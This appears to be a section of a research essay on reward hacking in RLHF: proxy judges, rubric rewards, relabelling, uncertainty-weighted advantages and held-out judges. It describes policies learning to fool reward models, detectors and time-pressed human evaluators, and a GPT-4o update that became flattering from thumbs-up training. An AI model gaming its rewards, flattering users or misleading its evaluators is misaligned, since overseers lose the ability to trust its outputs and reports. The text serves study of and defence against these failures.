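Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used this set-up for summarizing posts and following instructions. In the summarizing runs with a 1-billion-parameter model, the gold score peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 from the starting model and then collapsed, while the proxy's score kept rising. As the policy drifted, the judge's accuracy on the policy's new answers fell towards 50%, which is no better than guessing.

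Training on an imperfect judge doesn't always end this way. After reinforcement learning, the gold model preferred a 3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 90% of the time, up from 36%. On instruction following, however, the same training reduced a similar preference rate from 48% to 42% for that model, and from 38% to 27% for a smaller one. The proxy also worked much better when it had learned from several labelled pairs per prompt than from one, until it began to overfit.

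The gold model is only another reward model, so a trick that fools both models would look like progress.

### Marking guides as rewards

Gao's set-up uses a reward model that gives each answer a single number. For essays and plans, developers increasingly ask a language model to apply a marking guide, or rubric. Each item in the guide is a yes-or-no question about the answer, and the reward is a weighted sum:

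reward = w₁ × (1 if the answer meets criterion 1, otherwise 0) + w₂ × (1 if it meets criterion 2, otherwise 0) + …

Training a model against the judge is the closest existing practice to the amended form of premise 1, which holds that oversight comes down to a series of yes-or-no judgments. Its success depends heavily on the questions the judge is given. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on picking the better of two answers in difficult cases. It was right 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% of the time, worse than guessing, with a rubric that a model had written after seeing only the prompt.

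Shen and colleagues raised the figure to 73.3% by improving the guides. A model first drafts criteria after reading eight sample answers. If more than two of the answers meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. "The plan discusses costs" might become "the plan includes the cost of storage" and "the plan says what happens if fuel prices double". This helps because a criterion that every answer meets gives the policy no information about which answer to imitate, which is also why A(1 − A) matters in training. The method also drops criteria that repeat others or favour a weak model's answers over a strong model's.

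Repetition matters because errors in overlapping criteria don't cancel out. If 20 equally good criteria have independent errors, their sum is far more reliable than any one of them. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the 20 criteria carry only as much information as about 1.9 independent ones (20/(1 + 19 × 0.5)). Shen and colleagues therefore choose weights that correct for the correlations, which they can estimate without knowing which answers are better.

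The guides then served as rewards for training two small models on open-ended requests. The reward rose by up to 160% for one model and 60% for the other, compared with 10% to 20% for earlier kinds of guide. Reward also rises when a model starts to overoptimize, so the better evidence is that both models improved on two separate benchmarks, one of them about health.

The theory behind the guides assumes that meeting each criterion makes an answer more likely to be good. This may be true of the answers a model writes before training but not of those it writes afterwards. For example, a plan that mentions storage costs is probably more careful than one that doesn't, until the model learns that adding a sentence about storage earns a point. So even if a guide is accurate on a fixed set of answers, meeting its criteria can stop being a sign of quality during training.

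### Policies that learn to please people

People are vulnerable to the same process. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024), a model trained on the approval of evaluators who had little time to check its work became better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. In the terms of the orders program, the judge's false accept rate rose because the policy had changed.

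In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering, and linked the problem to training on users' thumbs-up ratings, one of the simplest forms of accept-or-reject judgment. Users may have judged correctly whether they liked an answer, but people can like answers that aren't good, and training made such answers more common.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* describes a similar risk with labellers who know less than the model. If a labeller sometimes ranks a confident falsehood above an honest answer, training rewards the falsehoods she fails to catch. Having an expert check every answer would be too expensive, so the paper's method uses a lie detector to pick the answers where an expert's check is most likely to matter. Training then puts some pressure on the detector too, because the model is rewarded for falsehoods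 that fool both the labeller and the detector.

### Reward models that learned from weak labels

The argument from classifiers requires a reward model trained on a weak supervisor's labels, but none of the reward models in these experiments were trained that way. Burns and colleagues left reinforcement learning with such a reward model to future work.

Yang and colleagues come close to this test in one respect. They train a small model on a sample of human or AI preferences and use it to estimate how much each token (a word or word fragment) improves or worsens an answer. A larger model, with up to 16.8 times as many parameters, then learns from only the most important 30% of tokens. The larger model improved more this way than when it learned from all the tokens.

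But the small model is used only to select which parts of existing answers deserve attention, and the original labels still determine which answer counts as better. The policy also learns from a fixed collection of texts and never writes new answers for the small model to score, so it cannot learn to exploit the small model's mistakes. The result shows that a weak model can help train a strong one, but it doesn't settle the question about reinforcement learning.

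A direct test of premise 4 could use a gold model. A small model would learn from the gold model's labels and then label new pairs of answers to train a large reward model. A second large reward model would learn directly from the gold labels. Two copies of a policy would then train, one against each reward model, and the gold model would score both throughout. If the two reward models were about equally accurate on held-out pairs but the gold score of the policy trained against the first one peaked earlier or lower, weak supervision would have left flaws that the accuracy test missed. If the two policies did equally well, premise 4 would be much more plausible than it is now.

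### Less training and less drift

A defender who accepts that heavy training makes a judge unreliable may still hope that a little training is enough. Developers commonly make only a few passes through the data for this reason. In the experiments by Ono and colleagues, the gold score rose at first, so a developer who stopped at the right moment would have had a better policy than she started with.

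It is hard to know when to stop training, because the proxy judge's score keeps rising after the outputs' actual quality has peaked. Only a better judge can locate that peak. Developers with occasional access to trusted labels could use them to check the policy periodically. For outputs that nobody can evaluate, they would have to decide in advance how much training is safe, based on tasks that people can evaluate.

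A penalty for drifting limits training automatically, but its strength, β, matters a great deal. Ono and colleagues found that when β was 0.001, the gold score collapsed with both ordinary training and their own more cautious method. Raising β to 0.005 or 0.01 helped the cautious method, which then beat ordinary training with the same penalty. A stronger penalty also restricts useful changes, because the KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved, not whether it moved towards better answers.

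### New labels for new outputs

A judge becomes less accurate as the policy changes, so an obvious remedy is to keep labelling the policy's latest outputs and retraining the judge on them. For example, if many programs now return stored answers, a supervisor who looks at a sample will notice, label those programs as bad and retrain the judge to reject them.

Razin and colleagues provide some evidence for this by varying the source of the labelled answers. They trained one reward model only on answers from the policy it would later be used to train, and another only on an existing collection of answers from other models.

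| Source of the labelled answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the existing collection | Variance of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |
| Half from each | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| The existing collection | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |

A developer who chose the reward model with the highest accuracy on the existing collection would have picked the last one, which was the least accurate on the answers that mattered for training. Reward models of this kind were poor training signals and tended to cause overoptimization. However, the experiment compares labels collected before training and doesn't test repeated relabelling as the policy changes.

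New labels can correct only the mistakes that the labeller recognizes. In this experiment the labels came from the ground truth, but a weak supervisor who rejects every long program would keep doing so in each new round, and a supervisor who can't follow a plan would approve the new plan for the same reasons as the old one. Relabelling works best when the judge fails on unfamiliar outputs that a person could easily assess.

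### Rewards that allow for uncertainty

When trusted labels are scarce, training can at least rely less on verdicts that look unreliable. The simplest method is to train several reward models and reduce the reward where they disagree. This fails when the models share a mistake, because they then agree and the reward is not reduced.

Ono and colleagues propose a method that needs only one reward model. They observe that an answer's advantage matters mostly through its sign, which determines whether training makes the answer more or less likely. If the reward model scores a bad answer slightly above the group's average, training makes that answer more likely. They therefore ask how much the reward model would have to change before the sign flipped.

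A reward model usually converts an answer into a long list of numbers, called features, and then computes the score as a weighted sum of them. If only those final weights can change, the smallest change that flips the sign has a size of

Δ = |advantage| / distance between the answer's features and the group's average features

An answer that is very unusual for the reward model but gets a nearly average score has a small Δ, so the sign of its advantage flips easily. The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is a limit it recalculates for each batch. With ε = 0.04, an answer with Δ = 0.2 keeps 80% of its advantage. An answer with Δ = 0.02 gets a factor of −1, so training pushes the policy in the opposite direction from the one the reward model's score implies. In one set of runs, Ono and colleagues chose ε so that this reversal affected 40% of answers.

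The table shows how often the gold model preferred the policy's answer to a human-written reference. The ensemble uses three reward models, each smaller than the model used alone.

| Task and policy | Before training | Ordinary training | Ensemble | Reweighted by Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
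| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

Reweighting made the biggest difference where ordinary training had gone badly. On instruction following, it turned a loss into a gain for both policies. It added almost nothing for the policies that had already learned to summarize well. Another method that also changes how the reward model trains reached 78.3% in the second row. With Pythia 1B, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's new answers stayed at around 60% instead of falling towards 50%.

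Ono and colleagues chose the settings for every method using the gold model's preferences, which a supervisor without ground truth couldn't do. The method also detects only fragile verdicts, so it can miss wrong verdicts that are stable. For example, a student judge that has learned its supervisor's prejudice against long programs may reject them by such a wide margin that no small change to its weights would reverse the verdict.

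### Judges that stay out of training

A developer can also keep one judge out of training and use it only to check the finished policy. The policy in the simplified example ended up returning stored answers 87% of the time, and the judge it trained on accepted 90% of its outputs. Suppose a second judge had, like the first, accepted 26% of the original programs, but always rejected programs that returned stored answers. It would now accept at most 13%, so its accept rate would have fallen by at least half while the first judge's more than tripled. The developer would know from this difference that something had gone wrong, without labeling any programs.

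If the second judge also accepted stored answers, both accept rates would rise. Two reward models trained by the same weak supervisor could easily share this flaw, so a reserve judge should ideally come from a different source, such as a person with more time or a test that measures the result directly.

If the developer responds to a bad result by adding the second judge to the reward, the policy can start learning to fool that judge too. On Redwood Research's blog, one author argues that training directly against a detector of misaligned models would probably work less well than trying several plausible training methods and choosing the ones that look better according to the detector. This is the filtering strategy from the start of the section, and it keeps the detector more useful because no model is trained on its output.

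Using a detector to choose between training methods still puts some optimization pressure on it. A developer who tries a hundred variations and keeps the one that scores best may have picked a method that happens to produce models the detector misjudges. She can reduce this risk by using the detector on small trial models to learn which methods work, and saving another judge for the model she means to deploy. But a judge she holds back can't be used to train the policy, so a supervisor with only one good judge has to choose between training with it and being able to trust its verdict afterwards.
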